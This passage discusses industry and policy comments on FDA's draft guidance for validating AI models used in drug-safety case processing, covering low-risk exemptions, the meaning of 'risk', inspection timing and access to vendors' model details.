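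BIO, the US biotechnology association, asked FDA to exempt models with little or no risk from its credibility plans and reports. FDA could reasonably waive a long file for a program that calculates dates. But the company would judge the risk itself, and in drug safety FDA might not see that judgement until an inspection. A one-page explanation of why the risk is low would take little effort and give the inspector something to check.

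The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy asked what "risk" means in FDA's draft. FDA's examples concern harm to patients, but parts of the draft seem to include harm to the information behind a regulatory decision. Case processing mostly involves the second kind of harm. A miscoded report rarely hurts the patient it describes, who has already had the reaction, but it can hurt later patients by weakening the evidence for a warning. A company that counted only direct harm could rate almost every safety agent as low-risk.

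FDA had not settled these points in final guidance by mid-2026. Fakhouri, who helped write the draft and now advises companies at the contract research firm Parexel, thinks its readers are partly responsible for the trouble. She told the health technology reporter Brittany Trang that FDA meant to be flexible, but that companies follow the guidance in the most conservative way possible to avoid risk. Their caution is understandable, because a company that chooses its own standard of evidence learns whether FDA accepts it only during an inspection, and by then the agent may have handled thousands of cases.

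BIO's other main concern was that drug companies often use models built and maintained by another firm, and may have no access to the details FDA wants. BIO asked FDA to find a way to obtain this information while protecting the supplier's trade secrets. The drug company would remain responsible for the reports under any such arrangement. It can still test the agent on its own past cases without knowing how the model works. However, it may not be able to detect a change the supplier hasn't disclosed, which is another reason to require advance notice of changes in the contract.
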